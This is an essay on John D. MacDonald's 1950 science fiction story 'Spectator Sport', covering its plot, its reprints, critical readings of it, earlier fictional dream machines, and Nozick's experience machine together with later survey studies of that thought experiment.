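# "Spectator Sport" by John D. MacDonald: a 1950 story of a future lived through machines

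## What happens in the story

"Spectator Sport" is a science fiction story of about 2,200 words by the American writer John D. MacDonald. The magazine *Thrilling Wonder Stories* printed it in February 1950. Its main character travels four hundred years into the future and finds a run-down city where people work and save only to get a permanent place inside a machine that feeds them experiences.

MacDonald (1916–1986) is best known today for his crime novels about Travis McGee, which began in 1964. In 1950 he was a prolific writer for the pulps, which were cheap fiction magazines. *Pickup* (2011), a post on The Trap of Solid Gold, a blog about his fiction, counts thirty-nine stories in *Dime Detective* alone between 1946 and 1952. He began publishing science fiction in February 1948 and wrote about fifty such stories, according to SF Encyclopedia's *MacDonald, John D*. Several of them appeared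 in *Thrilling Wonder Stories*, a science fiction pulp that sold for 25 cents.

Television was still new in 1950, when roughly one American household in ten owned a set. Some doctors criticized lobotomy, an operation that cuts nerve fibers in the brain's frontal lobes, but the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz, who introduced it for psychiatric patients, had shared the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1949. Around 50,000 people in the United States received lobotomies, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an essay on the operation's history.

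### Maddon's arrival

Dr. Rufus Maddon studies the physics of time. He and other like-minded experts have worked out how to send a person forward in time, and he makes the first trip, landing in his own city in 2350. He expects to look like a barbarian to the people there, but in the passages that The Trap of Solid Gold's *Spectator Sport* (2011) quotes, he recognizes the place.

Many of the buildings Maddon knew have collapsed, the shops are boarded up and the pavement is full of potholes. The few cars look slightly more advanced than the ones he left behind, but they are dented, dirty and noisy. In the park, weeds have grown up around the bronze statue of a General Murdy, who is still on his horse and covered in pigeons. Metal benches crumble into dust, according to the plot summary in Science Fiction Ruminations' *Future Media Short Story Review* (2022). People still wear the same clothes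 and speak the same English. Maddon looks for a newspaper or magazine and can't find one. He wonders if the transfer has gone wrong, or if he is dreaming, and then concludes that "in four hundred years nothing at all had been accomplished."

This is an odd opening for the magazine it appeared in. Radio Archives' *Thrilling Wonder Stories eBook February 1950* reproduces the issue's contents list, which includes a dancing girl on Ganymede, a confidence trickster in space and three survivors marooned on Mars. Maddon sees little more than the slightly better cars, though a reader of those other stories would expect the first man in the future to see marvels.

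As he limps out of the park, it puzzles him that nobody uses it and that everybody seems to be in a hurry. The hurry is stranger, because nobody in the city builds or repairs anything, and it is hard to see what people could be hurrying to do. MacDonald explains in the next scene that they have jobs and are saving up.

### The vans and the "lobe job"

Maddon wants to tell someone that he is the first man to travel through time, but nobody will stop to listen. He finally grabs a man and turns him around, and the man tells him to "go get a lobe job."

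The remark is a brush-off, roughly like "go get your head examined" in 1950, and Maddon has reason to take it that way, but it is also practical advice. Among the battered cars, he has noticed a number of well-kept, low white delivery trucks with WORLD SENSEWAYS on the side in gilt letters. World Senseways makes the experience machines and looks after the people connected to them. Smaller lettering on each truck names its division, such as the Feeder Division or the Hookup Division. A truck from the Lobotomy Division pulls up beside Maddon, and two husky men get out and force him inside.

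On a second reading, the lettering on the trucks reveals most of the plot. One division connects customers to the machine, another evidently keeps them fed, and the lobotomy crews pick up what Science Fiction Ruminations calls "the discontent." A distracted man who grabs strangers in the street would look like a routine case. Maddon seems to have told somebody that he came from the past, since word of it soon reached the head office, but the crew operated on him anyway.

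A lobotomy van was less fantastic in 1950 than it may look now. Walter Freeman, the best-known American promoter of the operation, first worked with a neurosurgeon who sawed two holes in the patient's skull and cut into the frontal lobes with a special instrument. Freeman later switched to a quicker method. According to The Paris Review, he slid a tool like an ice pick under each eyelid, hammered it through the eye socket into the brain and moved it about to cut the tissue he thought was causing the trouble. Astral Codex Ten explains that the bone there is thin and that, once the tool was through, the operator only had to turn it left and right. Practitioners disagreed about why lobotomy should help. Freeman presided over an estimated 3,500 lobotomies between 1936 and 1967. MacDonald only had to imagine the operation getting faster and more casual until a delivery crew could do it on its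 rounds.

### Handriss and his history lesson

The scene changes to the office of Roger K. Handriss, regional director of World Senseways, who is counting the days until he retires and gets a permanent connection of his own. Word reaches the office that one of the vans has picked up and lobotomized a man who said he came from the past.

Handriss checks Maddon's story against the contents of his pockets, which someone has brought him: some twentieth-century change, several membership cards of the period and a letter that mentions a book Maddon wrote on time travel. Handriss confirms that the book was published in 1950, so some records of the past survive, even though Maddon could not find a newspaper. He accepts the evidence and acknowledges that the company has done Maddon "a great wrong."

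He does not act on this straight away. The coins and cards have made him think about the period they come from, and he gives a colleague called Al a short lecture on it. The Trap of Solid Gold quotes much of the speech, which is the story's only explanation of how the world got this way.

Handriss says the people of 1950 already "had the secrets" but failed to use them for another four years, which puts the turning point in 1954. Readers first saw the story in early 1950, so MacDonald was asking them to imagine the change arriving almost at once, followed by nearly four centuries in which nothing else happened.

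Handriss thinks they should have seen it sooner, because Aldous Huxley had already given them a clue with "his literary invention of the Feelies." The feelies, from Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), are films that the audience can also feel and smell. Viewers hold metal knobs on the arms of their cinema seats, and when two people kiss on the screen, everyone feels it on their own lips while an organ pumps out matching scents. Huxley meant this as satire, but Handriss reads it as a good product idea that the engineers of the day were too busy to pick up.

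He says their energies went into "wars and rumors of wars," random scientific advancement and "sociological disruptions." He lists science with war as another waste of effort. The phrase about wars comes from the Gospel of Matthew, where it describes the troubles before the end of the world. A few lines later in the story, he calls the permanent connection "as close to heaven as man can get." The religious language may be only a salesman's habit, but it fits his view of history, in which a time of troubles lasted until 1954 and people have been content ever since.

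The one hopeful sign the man from the future finds in Maddon's period is television, which he calls Video. He says millions of people were starting to sit in front of the screens, content "even with that crude excuse for entertainment." Millions were already doing so when the issue went on sale.

Handriss also explains the state of the city. He tells Al that all the efforts of world society now go into World Senseways, and nobody wastes any on changing "a perfectly acceptable status quo." That is why the streets have broken pavement and weeds while the white trucks are clean. Handriss mentions no coup or conquest. In his version, people wanted this life and a company gave it to them. Critics have argued over whether that makes the story an attack on capitalism.

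### The compensation

Then an attendant or someone like him leads Maddon in.

 He walks "with the clumsiness of an overgrown child," and Handriss has to decide what to do about him.

Handriss considers two remedies and rejects both. Re-educating Maddon would take too much of the company's time. Handriss thinks Maddon could be sent back to 1950, but worries that this might bring a flood of other travelers into the future. Neither objection has much to do with Maddon's own interests.

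Handriss awards Maddon a Perm, the lifelong connection that everyone in 2350 wants and most men spend their working lives saving for. He thinks this is generous, since he has looked into a complaint, found the company at fault, and offered its most expensive product for free. Nobody asks Maddon whether he wants it, and after the lobotomy he probably could not give a meaningful answer. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's later thought experiment about an "experience machine", people choose for themselves whether to connect.

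### Temp, Perm and the operation

World Senseways sells its experiences in two grades. Temp is temporary and comes through home sets, much as television does. "Every man can have Temp," Handriss tells Al. Perm, short for Permanent, costs far more and lasts for the rest of the customer's life. Handriss has evidently tried Temp, because he thinks of Perm as "so much better than the Temp stuff" (quoted in Science Fiction Ruminations). He attributes the difference to the nerve ends. Perm goes in through the nerves, while a home set presumably has to work from outside the body.

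The two grades together keep the city more or less running. Temp gives everybody a taste of the dreams, and so a reason to go to work. In Science Fiction Ruminations' reading, the masses work because they are promised that they can spend their last years inside the dreams. Even the regional director is on the same plan as the people in the street, which helps to explain why nobody in the story is looking for a way out.

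The operation itself is the most horrible part of the story, and workmen carry it out. The steps here follow the summary in Science Fiction Ruminations, which takes only the name of the graft directly from MacDonald:

- They detach Maddon's main motor nerves, the ones that carry commands from the brain to the muscles.
- They flay the palms of his hands and the soles of his feet.
- They dab on a "sticky nerve graft."
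- They slice off his eyelids.

The summary does not explain each step, but the reasons are fairly easy to guess. A man who dreams he is riding a horse would thrash about if his muscles still obeyed him. Palms and soles are rich in touch receptors, so they are a sensible place to attach a machine that has to supply the feel of a rein or a floor. Without eyelids, he cannot shut out the picture. If this is right, every cut both makes the product work better and makes it harder for the customer to leave. The name "Permanent" is accurate, because there is no practical way back.

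MacDonald describes all this in a flat tone. The reviewer at Science Fiction Ruminations compares the emotional level to step-by-step instructions for installing an internet connection. The comparison fits, because the workmen think they are doing an installation and go through the steps competently. Nobody gloats over Maddon or feels sick. Without a villain to hate or a horrified bystander to share the reaction, only the reader is in a position to object.

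The office scene works the same way. Handriss is polite, regrets the error, and thinks carefully about how to make up for it. But he cannot see that his remedy finishes what the lobotomy began, because he and everyone he knows consider that remedy the best thing that can happen to a person.

### Inside the tubes

Once connected, the clients lie in the tubes of the underground railway, where World Senseways monitors them and feeds them on a programmed schedule. This also comes from the summary in Science Fiction Ruminations, not from a quoted line. It fits the rest of the city, since people who are either at work or plugged in have less use for trains, and reusing the tunnels avoids building anything new.

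The clients live through surprisingly ordinary adventures, as cowboys on the range or as investigators of a murder in some dark city. The company has access to their every nerve and has had four centuries to improve the programs, but it still sells the plots that filled American newsstands in 1950. MacDonald was selling murder stories to *Dime Detective* himself in those years, and the review at Science Fiction Ruminations praises him for making pulp adventure the future's great delusion rather than its scenery. The old plots also make practical sense, because if all invention stopped in the 1950s, nobody has been around to write new ones.

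Maddon enters this world with the best connection the company can offer. The Trap of Solid Gold avoids spoiling the last scene, promising only an ending that will leave "lovers of the written word" breathless. The reviewer at Science Fiction Ruminations reveals more in the discussion under the review. The people around Maddon envy him, and Handriss, who is still waiting for his own retirement, reflects that some day he will be lying next to him.

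## Where the story was reprinted and how critics have read it

Most pulp stories were never reprinted, but "Spectator Sport" appeared in a hardcover anthology within two years, and editors kept reprinting it into the 1980s. Critics have disagreed about what MacDonald was attacking, or whether he was attacking anything in particular.

### The reprints

| Year | Book | Editors | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
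| 1952 | *Omnibus of Science Fiction* | Groff Conklin | Crown |
| 1963 | *Fifty Short Science Fiction Tales* | Isaac Asimov and Groff Conklin | Collier |
| 1978 | *Other Times, Other Worlds* (MacDonald's own stories) | MacDonald and Martin H. Greenberg | Fawcett Gold Medal |
| 1979 | *Science Fiction of the Fifties* | Martin H. Greenberg and Joseph D. Olander | Avon |
| 1984 | *The Great SF Stories 12 (1950)* | Isaac Asimov and Martin H. Greenberg | DAW |

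The dates of the four anthologies come from the Science Fiction Awards Database's *John D. MacDonald*, and the date of the 1978 collection from SF Encyclopedia.

Conklin's *Omnibus* held forty-three stories and cost $3.50, fourteen times the price of the magazine. Other publishers soon issued shorter versions. In Britain, Grayson & Grayson published twenty-two of the stories in two hardcovers in 1953 and 1954, with "Spectator Sport" in the one called *Strange Adventures in Science Fiction*. In 1956 the American paperback house Berkley published only eleven, including MacDonald's, as *Science Fiction Omnibus*, which sold for 35 cents and was reissued in 1963. Somebody at each firm may have thought highly of the story, though its short length also made it easy to include.

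The Berkley title causes some confusion because Everett Bleiler and T. E. Dikty had published another *Science Fiction Omnibus* in 1952, which combined two of their annual best-of-the-year volumes. That book contains a different MacDonald story, "Flaw", a gloomy piece about space travel told by an astronaut's widow.

*Fifty Short Science Fiction Tales* probably did the most to keep the story in circulation. Asimov and Conklin wanted pieces only a few pages long. Collier reprinted the paperback repeatedly through the 1960s and 1970s, and Scribner reissued it in 1997. Author Wars' *Spectator Sport*, a web page on the story's editions, lists thirty-eight book printings, eighteen of them of this anthology. An Italian edition came out in 1965, the year Author Wars' *John D. MacDonald* gives for the translation "Lo sport dello spettatore".

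Greenberg, a political scientist who became a prolific anthologist, worked on the last three books in the table. According to The Trap of Solid Gold, he called the story "a minor classic" in his short introduction to it in the 1978 collection. He evidently meant it, since he used the story again in 1979 and 1984.

The story appeared in five books in thirty-two years, but largely through the choices of three editors. Conklin, Asimov and Greenberg each picked it at least twice, and Asimov edited one of the books with Conklin and another with Greenberg. Bleiler and Dikty chose "Flaw" for their 1950 annual and "Game for Blondes" for their 1953 one, but the Science Fiction Awards Database has no record of them choosing "Spectator Sport".

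Even so, the story was anthologized more often than any of MacDonald's other science fiction. The same database lists it in four anthologies, "Game for Blondes" in three, and each of his other stories in one or two. It was also among the sixteen stories that he and Greenberg chose for a single paperback from his fifty or so works of science fiction.

Readers' opinions are much harder to find. The *Omnibus* contained forty-three stories, so even good sales figures would be little evidence of what readers thought of any one of them. A few people have left comments under blog posts. One commenter at The Trap of Solid Gold read the story in *Science Fiction Omnibus* as a child, several years before discovering MacDonald's novels, and another, also a childhood reader, reread it decades later in the original pulp. A commenter at Science Fiction Ruminations remembers picking up *Fifty Short Science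 Fiction Tales* from a school library's discard shelf about forty years ago. These comments come only from people who remembered the story, or at least the book, so they leave out readers who forgot it.

### Franklin: a projection of capitalism

The best-known critic to mention the story is H. Bruce Franklin, a Marxist cultural historian who wrote on Herman Melville, prison literature and science fiction. Stanford University dismissed him in 1972 over speeches he made during antiwar protests, and that year he also published an anthology of Stalin's theoretical writings.

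The Trap of Solid Gold quotes at length a passage in which Franklin argues that the "Anglo-American empires" have decayed so far that some of their science fiction borders on "a Marxist analysis." He names nine works, including "Spectator Sport" and MacDonald's earlier story "Trojan Horse Laugh", and calls them "good projections of what capitalism might become if it were not destroyed."

The blog does not say where Franklin published this. It very probably comes from "Change, SF, and Marxism: Open or Closed Universes?", a 1973 symposium in the journal *Science-Fiction Studies*. Franklin's list of his own publications, *Writings, Talks, & More*, places his contribution on pages 90 to 92. The other contributors were Franz Rottensteiner, James Blish, Ursula K. Le Guin and Chandler Davis, according to the issue's contents page at DePauw University. *A Response from a Marxist*, at Author Wars,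 records that Gregg Press reprinted the piece under that title in 1976. Franklin's phrase "does indeed border on" fits this origin, because it sounds like a reply to someone who had raised the question of Marxism in science fiction.

Franklin does not discuss "Spectator Sport" in the passage, so his reading has to be inferred from the other works he groups it with. Selling things to people has become a way of ruling them in Frederik Pohl and C. M. Kornbluth's *The Space Merchants*, J. G. Ballard's "The Subliminal Man", and Robert Sheckley's "Something for Nothing". In *The Space Merchants*, advertising agencies are more powerful than governments. In "The Subliminal Man", roadside signs flash hidden orders to buy. The hero of "Something for Nothing" orders whatever he likes from a wishing machine, then gets a bill he has to work off at hard labor.

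"Spectator Sport" belongs on that list in several respects. World Senseways is a company, with divisions and a regional director, and it sells a cheap product that makes people want the expensive one. If the whole world's effort goes into it, as Handriss claims, most people presumably work for World Senseways, directly or indirectly, and then hand their savings back to it for a Perm. Mining towns used to work similarly, with the employer paying the miners and also owning the only shop.

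Franklin's condition, "if it were not destroyed," also fits the story. He believed that capitalism was already dying and that Marxists were replacing it. In MacDonald's future, no revolution has come in four hundred years, and it is hard to see who would start one, since everybody wants the product and the vans pick up troublemakers.

The story lacks other things a Marxist would look for. It has an exploited class but no exploiting one, which makes it a rather odd picture of capitalism. Handriss talks about effort and waste but never mentions profit, and World Senseways has no visible owners, shareholders or competitors. Even Handriss has to wait for his Perm, and he doesn't seem to live off the people below him.

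Franklin could answer that he was writing about "advanced state capitalism," a system in which big business and government have more or less merged. World Senseways does look like that. It forces people into vans and operates on their brains, which an ordinary company has no power to do, and no police or courts appear to object. But this answer makes his reading very hard to test. If a company that behaves like a government counts as capitalism, a government department that ran the dream machines and charged for them would probably count too. Then nothing MacDonald could have written about who owned the machines would be evidence against Franklin's reading.

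According to the blog's paraphrase, Greenberg wrote in his 1978 introduction that Franklin had "praised" the story for its "social content." If Greenberg meant this passage, "praised" is too strong, since the story appears there only as one title in a list of nine.

### The reply: people want distraction

The reviewer at The Trap of Solid Gold calls Franklin's analysis "utterly wrongheaded." The reviewer argues that MacDonald was writing about people's need for distraction. In this reading, people take the easiest way out and somebody will always supply it, and MacDonald did not care whether the supplier was a government or a corporation.

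Part of the case is biographical. The reviewer calls MacDonald "a Keynesian at best," meaning roughly someone who wants the government to steady a market economy rather than replace it, and adds that he later moved away from even that. MacDonald was no Marxist, but Franklin's claim is about what the stories project, and a writer who is happy with capitalism can still describe a nasty form of it. The reviewer does not quote MacDonald's afterword to *Other Times, Other Worlds*, which would be the natural place to look for his own view.

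The reviewer's stronger argument compares the story with *Brave New World*, which depicts a very different society. In Huxley's novel a single government provides for everyone, controls the population, has abolished the family, and encourages casual sex and constant consumption. MacDonald's city has a company instead, and its streets have potholes. Yet both societies keep people quiet with pleasure rather than fear, Huxley's through the feelies and a drug called soma, and MacDonald's through Temp and Perm. Since this happens under both a state and a business, the reviewer reasons that the story is not mainly about business.

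The reviewer makes a good argument but passes over some of the differences. Huxley's government grows its citizens in bottles, conditions them to like the work it has planned for them, and rations out soma. MacDonald's people seem much like those of 1950, down to their clothes and slang, and nobody had to engineer them to want what World Senseways sells. This difference supports the reviewer, because it places the source of the trouble in ordinary human wishes.

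The people in charge differ too. One of Huxley's rulers, Mustapha Mond, has read Shakespeare and used to be a physicist. He knows what his society gave up for stability, and he can defend that choice against someone who hates it. Handriss has no idea that anything was lost, and he wants the dreams for himself. The reviewer writes that in both works the rulers control their subjects with these devices. This is true of Mond, but MacDonald's world may not have rulers in that sense, at least up to the level of regional director.

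The reviewer is probably right that MacDonald was not singling out capitalism, but the price of a Perm matters more to the story than "immaterial" suggests. MacDonald could have made World Senseways a government ministry and kept the ruined city and the vans, but the ending would have been weaker, because the gift to Maddon only looks generous if a Perm is expensive. If everyone received one free at sixty, Maddon would just be getting his early.

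The vans are also a problem for the reviewer's account, because a society that could hold people with pleasure alone would not need to lobotomize anybody. Most of the city evidently wants what World Senseways sells, but the company keeps a whole division for people who don't.

The same review praises the story as prophecy, saying that MacDonald recognized television as "the ultimate drug" while it was still a novelty. It also calls the medium the "great opiate of the masses," a phrase that comes from Marx's remark about religion, although the review rejects a Marxist reading of the story. MacDonald was right that television would spread, though it was already spreading when he wrote. Nearly nine in ten American households had a set by 1960.

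The reviewer thinks the story's real foresight concerns video games, and that anyone who has played an absorbing one, or has a child who does, will see the connection. A commenter under the post adds texting and Facebook. Games resemble the story's machines in how absorbing they are, but a player has to keep making decisions and moving their hands, while a Perm customer lies still. The reviews don't make clear whether customers can choose what happens in their dreams. Television is a closer match, since MacDonald's title suggests watching and Handriss compares the machines with people who sit in front of a screen.

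### Boaz: a society that has stopped

Joachim Boaz, who writes Science Fiction Ruminations, reviewed the story in 2022 as the sixteenth entry in a series on how science fiction imagined the media of the future. He gave it four out of five. He emphasizes that media in this future are a way "to maintain the status quo" and that, as a result, culture, society and politics have all stopped changing.

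Of the three readings, Boaz's depends least on evidence from outside the text. Maddon and Handriss agree that the world has stood still, and Handriss is pleased about it. Boaz's reading also accounts for the company, which is a problem for the other two. Franklin's reading depends on the company standing for capitalism, while The Trap of Solid Gold's depends on it not mattering. Boaz argues that people work in order to stop working and dream, so their labor never goes into changing anything, no matter who owns the machines.

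The dreams are old pulp plots, and Boaz makes more of this than the other critics do. In a comment under his review, he calls the story a "weird commentary on pulp narratives" and finds it funny that a pulp author wrote it. He does not say that MacDonald was mocking his own readers, and the text gives no firm reason to think so. But people who bought *Thrilling Wonder Stories* to spend an evening in another world would very likely have noticed the resemblance between their reading and the dreams in the story.

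Boaz also uses the story to dispute SF Encyclopedia's claim that none of MacDonald's science fiction significantly anticipates the "ebullient pessimism" of his later crime novels. The encyclopedia uses that phrase for the outlook of Meyer, Travis McGee's friend and adviser, who is cheerful company but thinks humanity's chances are poor. It says his outlook increasingly sets the tone of the series from 1966 onward. Boaz counters that "Spectator Sport" already shows a future in which everyone is excited about slipping into delusion.

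They use the phrase a little differently. Meyer is cheerful although he can see what is coming, while the people of 2350 are cheerful because they can't see that anything is wrong. The pessimism in the story is MacDonald's. The encyclopedia's use of the phrase also refers to the McGee novels' anger about what people were doing to Florida and the planet, which is absent from "Spectator Sport". The park in the story is full of weeds because people have neglected it, not because they have poisoned it.

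On the main point, though, Boaz seems to be right. The story is deeply pessimistic despite its light tone, because the human race gives up on the future and feels good about it. MacDonald wrote other early stories of this kind. In the discussion under the review, another reader describes "Flaw" as somber and "A Child Is Crying" (1948) as really bleak, and finds in several of the stories the idea that human minds are stuck in the Stone Age while technology advances quickly. The encyclopedia's entry, last updated in June 2025, still contains the sentence.

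One commenter in the same discussion also read the story politically, calling it "a fable of now" about the global capitalism of the early twenty-first century. In the commenter's view, this system makes people feel that their lives are not their own and then sells them virtual worlds as a comfort. The commenter linked the story to the situationists, a group of radical artists and theorists, based mainly in France, who argued in the 1950s and 1960s that people under modern capitalism had become spectators of their own lives. Boaz replied sympathetically and called the story's future a "capitalist wasteland."

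This version is easier to defend than Franklin's, because it doesn't depend on an owning class or a theory of where history is going. Its weakness is the claim that people are unhappy to begin with. The vans suggest that some are, and people who save all their lives to get away from their city can't think much of it. But Handriss finds his world perfectly acceptable and looks forward to something he believes will be even better.

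## How it compares with other pleasure machines in fiction, philosophy and the laboratory

### Earlier dream machines

Handriss credits the idea behind World Senseways to Huxley's feelies. Two pulp writers, Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt, had described something much closer to it in 1930, two years before *Brave New World*.

Their story "The City of the Living Dead" appeared in *Science Wonder Stories* that May. According to *The City of the Living Dead Fletcher Pratt, Laurence Manning* (2020), a post on the blog A Jagged Orbit, a man named Hal Hallstrom climbs out of an isolated mountain valley and finds a deserted city with one lighted skyscraper. Inside, rows of what look like giant silver ingots turn out to be living people wrapped in wire. Machines had taken over transport, manufacturing and art, and people came to rely on made-up adventures for meaning. Eventually surgeons exposed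 their nerves and connected them with silver wires to adventure machines, which also fed them. Anyone who chose this gave the government everything they owned, and for most people the operation was too complex to undo.

This anticipated most of the Perm by twenty years. Manning soon returned to the subject on his own in "The City of Sleep", the third story in his series *The Man Who Awoke*. Telltale Books' *The City of Sleep* dates the story to the May 1933 *Wonder Stories*. According to Wikipedia's *Virtual reality in fiction*, people in the series can choose the life they want and have a machine feed it to them as electrical impulses, which take the place of everything they would normally see, hear and feel.

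Stanley Weinbaum imagined a gentler device in *Pygmalion's Spectacles* (1935). Professor Ludwig has built something like a gas mask, with goggles and a mouthpiece, that surrounds one viewer with a film he can see, hear, taste and smell. If the story interests the viewer, his own mind supplies the sense of touch. Dan Burke tries it in a New York hotel room. He spends what feels like two days in a forest paradise, falls in love with a girl named Galatea and says he won't leave. After nearly five hours he falls off his chair and is back in the room with a headache. Ludwig has already failed to sell the invention to a camera company, which complained that the picture wasn't clear, the device cost too much and only one person could use it at a time.

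History of Information's *"Pygmalion's Spectacles," Probably the First Comprehensive and Specific Fictional Model* credits Weinbaum with probably the first detailed fictional account of virtual reality, and the goggles do resemble a modern headset. But Dan has no effect on what happens. Ludwig recorded Dan's side of the conversation beforehand in his own voice, presumably including the lines about refusing to leave. SF Encyclopedia's *Virtual Reality* treats interaction as essential and points out that the feelies lack it, and the same is true of Ludwig's film.

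Arthur C. Clarke's "The Lion of Comarre" came out six months before "Spectator Sport". Radio Archives lists it in the August 1949 *Thrilling Wonder Stories*, along with MacDonald's own "Amphiskios", about four people hunted in a game. Readers' summaries of Clarke's story on Goodreads describe a thirty-first-century society that thinks it has discovered everything. Richard Peyton III, who wants to be an engineer, sets out to find a legendary city from which nobody returns. Machines there keep people in happy dreams. He tries to rescue the dreamers, but they don't want to be rescued.

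Clarke's stagnant world and contented dreamers are similar enough to MacDonald's that MacDonald may have picked up the idea from Clarke's story, which ran in an issue that also included MacDonald's work. But pulp magazines often bought stories months ahead, so he could have finished "Spectator Sport" before Clarke's story went on sale. None of the reviews offers evidence either way.

All of these stories appeared in the same magazine, which changed its name from *Science Wonder Stories* to *Wonder Stories* in 1930 and to *Thrilling Wonder Stories* in 1936. It had featured four dream machines before MacDonald's. SF Encyclopedia's history of the theme also includes E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live in separate cells and get all their entertainment from a global network. By 1950 the basic idea was at least two decades old, and arguably four decades old if Forster's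 story counts.

### What MacDonald adds

MacDonald's main contribution is the business around the machine. Manning and Pratt's dreamers have one conscious caretaker, who is more than a hundred years old. The last of the surgeons took him out of his own dream to maintain the system and change the adventure tapes, and he admits he can do this only for a few friends. Civilization seems to have collapsed because so many people plugged in and left the machines to run everything.

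World Senseways has avoided this for four centuries, apparently because its customers have to pay first. People still saving for a Perm can drive the trucks, feed the customers and do the hookups, much as today's workers pay for today's pensioners. The high price therefore keeps enough people awake to do the work. If the company sold Perms cheaply, or to people of thirty, it might have only one old man left to change the tapes.

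Manning and Pratt's customers also pay, but they hand everything they have to a government in a single payment when they enter. MacDonald's characters have to save up, so the dream matters to them long before they get it, and he can show a whole city organized around waiting.

MacDonald also changes what happens to the visitor. Maddon never gets back to 1950 to warn anyone, whereas the other three visitors all come back out. Hallstrom gets home and, as an old man, tells young couples who are about to leave the valley what he saw, as a warning. Peyton leaves Comarre with a scientist's unfinished journal and plans for more research. Dan Burke is miserable for months, then cheers up immediately when he learns that Ludwig's niece played Galatea.

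MacDonald soon returned to dreamers in his first science fiction novel, *Wine of the Dreamers*, which ran in *Startling Stories* in May 1950 and came out as a book in 1951. Part of it takes place at a secret military spaceflight project on Earth in 1975. The rest is set on a distant planet whose human inhabitants can influence people on Earth while asleep themselves. They believe Earth is only a dream, so they feel free to toy with it. MacDonald said the novel was about how "when original purposes are forgotten, the uses of ritual can be destructive."

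The dreamers in the novel directly harm strangers without knowing it. The harm in "Spectator Sport" is less direct, since the cowboys and murderers in a Perm are presumably not real people, but the city suffers from neglect. In a comment under the review at The Trap of Solid Gold, the blogger says MacDonald was already backing away from science fiction when "Spectator Sport" appeared, although he had yet to publish any of his three novels in the genre.

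In "Good Night, Sophie" (1963, translated into English in 1973), by the Italian writer Lino Aldani, future audiences experience films as vivid dreams. The main character is a star of these films, so the reader sees the people who make the dreams, whereas the reviews of "Spectator Sport" mention only people who install, maintain or buy them.

### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known pleasure machine in philosophy is the experience machine in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It takes up only a few pages of a book that is mainly a defense of a minimal state. Nozick introduces it while discussing how people should treat animals, to ask whether anything matters in a life besides how it feels from the inside.

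Nozick asks you to imagine that neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. Businesses have studied many people's lives and put together a large library of experiences. You choose enough for two years, and while you are in the tank you believe that everything is really happening. Then you come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next batch. Other people can plug in too, so you don't have to stay outside to look after them. He asks if you would do this for life.

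Nozick thinks most of us would refuse, and he suggests three reasons. We want to do certain things, and the machine gives us only the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has been floating in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", and it makes little sense to ask whether that person is brave or kind. Finally, the machine limits us to a world that people have made, and some of us want to be in touch with something deeper.

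Nozick argues against the view that only felt experience matters. If that view were right, a machine that reliably gave you better experiences would give you a better life, and you would have no good reason to refuse it. Since we seem to have good reasons to refuse, something else must matter to us. The argument covers more than pleasure, because the machine could provide struggle and sadness to anyone who wanted them.

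Nozick's argument works only if people refuse the machine because they value something besides experience. Someone who refuses because it might break down, or because electrodes are disgusting, could still think that only experience matters. Nozick included details such as the large library of experiences and the breaks every two years partly to deal with this kind of worry.

### How the Perm differs

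There is no evidence that Nozick had read MacDonald, but the Perm is similar enough to Nozick's machine for all three of his reasons to apply. Customers experience riding the range without ever riding a horse. It's hard to say what sort of person someone in the tubes is, since nothing they decide has any consequences. And their world is entirely man-made, including its pulp clichés. Handriss might dispute the third reason, because he already thinks of the Perm as nearly heaven and doesn't expect anything deeper.

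The two machines differ on consent. Nozick asks whether you would plug into his, and the thought experiment depends on your answer. Ordinary citizens in 2350 choose a Perm, though under some pressure, whereas Handriss chooses Maddon's for him. A Perm may be the best thing left for Maddon by then, because the realistic alternative is life as a brain-damaged stranger in a ruined city, but the company caused the brain damage.

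Nozick's customers also come out regularly and can presumably stop, while the operation for a Perm seems to rule this out. That makes the Perm a worse test of what people value, because someone who cared only about pleasant experiences could sensibly refuse it, since he couldn't complain or leave if the dreams went bad. Nozick makes it clear that his customers don't know they are dreaming, but the reviews don't establish whether Perm customers know.

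Upkeep is the other large difference. Nozick tells the reader to ignore the question of who will service the machines if everyone plugs in, which is reasonable because he wants to know what makes a life go well. MacDonald builds his plot around that question. The trucks, the savings and Handriss's long wait for retirement all exist because somebody has to stay outside the machines.

### Do people really refuse?

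Unlike Nozick, later philosophers surveyed people about the machine, partly because they suspected that people refuse it out of attachment to the life they already have. Psychologists call this status quo bias, a preference for things as they are simply because they are that way.

Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked undergraduates to imagine that an official comes to the door and tells them they have been in an experience machine all along, by mistake. They can unplug, or they can stay connected and forget the conversation. De Brigard gave different students different information about their real lives:

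- When the real person was a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay connected.
- When the real person was a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to stay.
- When the official gave no details except that real life was very different, 46 percent chose to stay.

If contact with reality mattered to everyone as much as Nozick suggests, far more students should have left, at least in the second and third cases. But status quo bias can't fully explain the results either, because about half of the students gave up the only life they knew for one they knew almost nothing about. Those who stayed may also have cared about more than how they felt. Some may have been thinking of friends and family, even if these people had turned out to be part of the program.

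Dan Weijers tried to remove the effect of people's preference for the familiar in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). When he used a scenario close to Nozick's, 84 percent of participants refused to plug in, some for reasons the scenario was supposed to exclude, such as the machine failing. He then asked people to choose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half much more. In this version, 55 percent thought the machine would be better for him.

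Weijers's stranger has much in common with a citizen of 2350. People in MacDonald's city have moved between Temp and the street for years, although they know it, and the street has little to offer. Handriss also chooses for a stranger when he gives Maddon a Perm. Judging by the survey, many people today would make the same choice, though perhaps not if they had to watch the operation.

The operation could matter a lot. In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared several ways of delivering the experiences. They found that 29 percent of participants would plug into a machine, but 53 percent would take a pill with a similar effect. People evidently object to the tank and the electrodes as well as to the unreality. World Senseways sells something much nastier than a tank to nearly everyone. Long familiarity might explain this, since people can get used to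 frightening surgery when everyone they know is looking forward to it.

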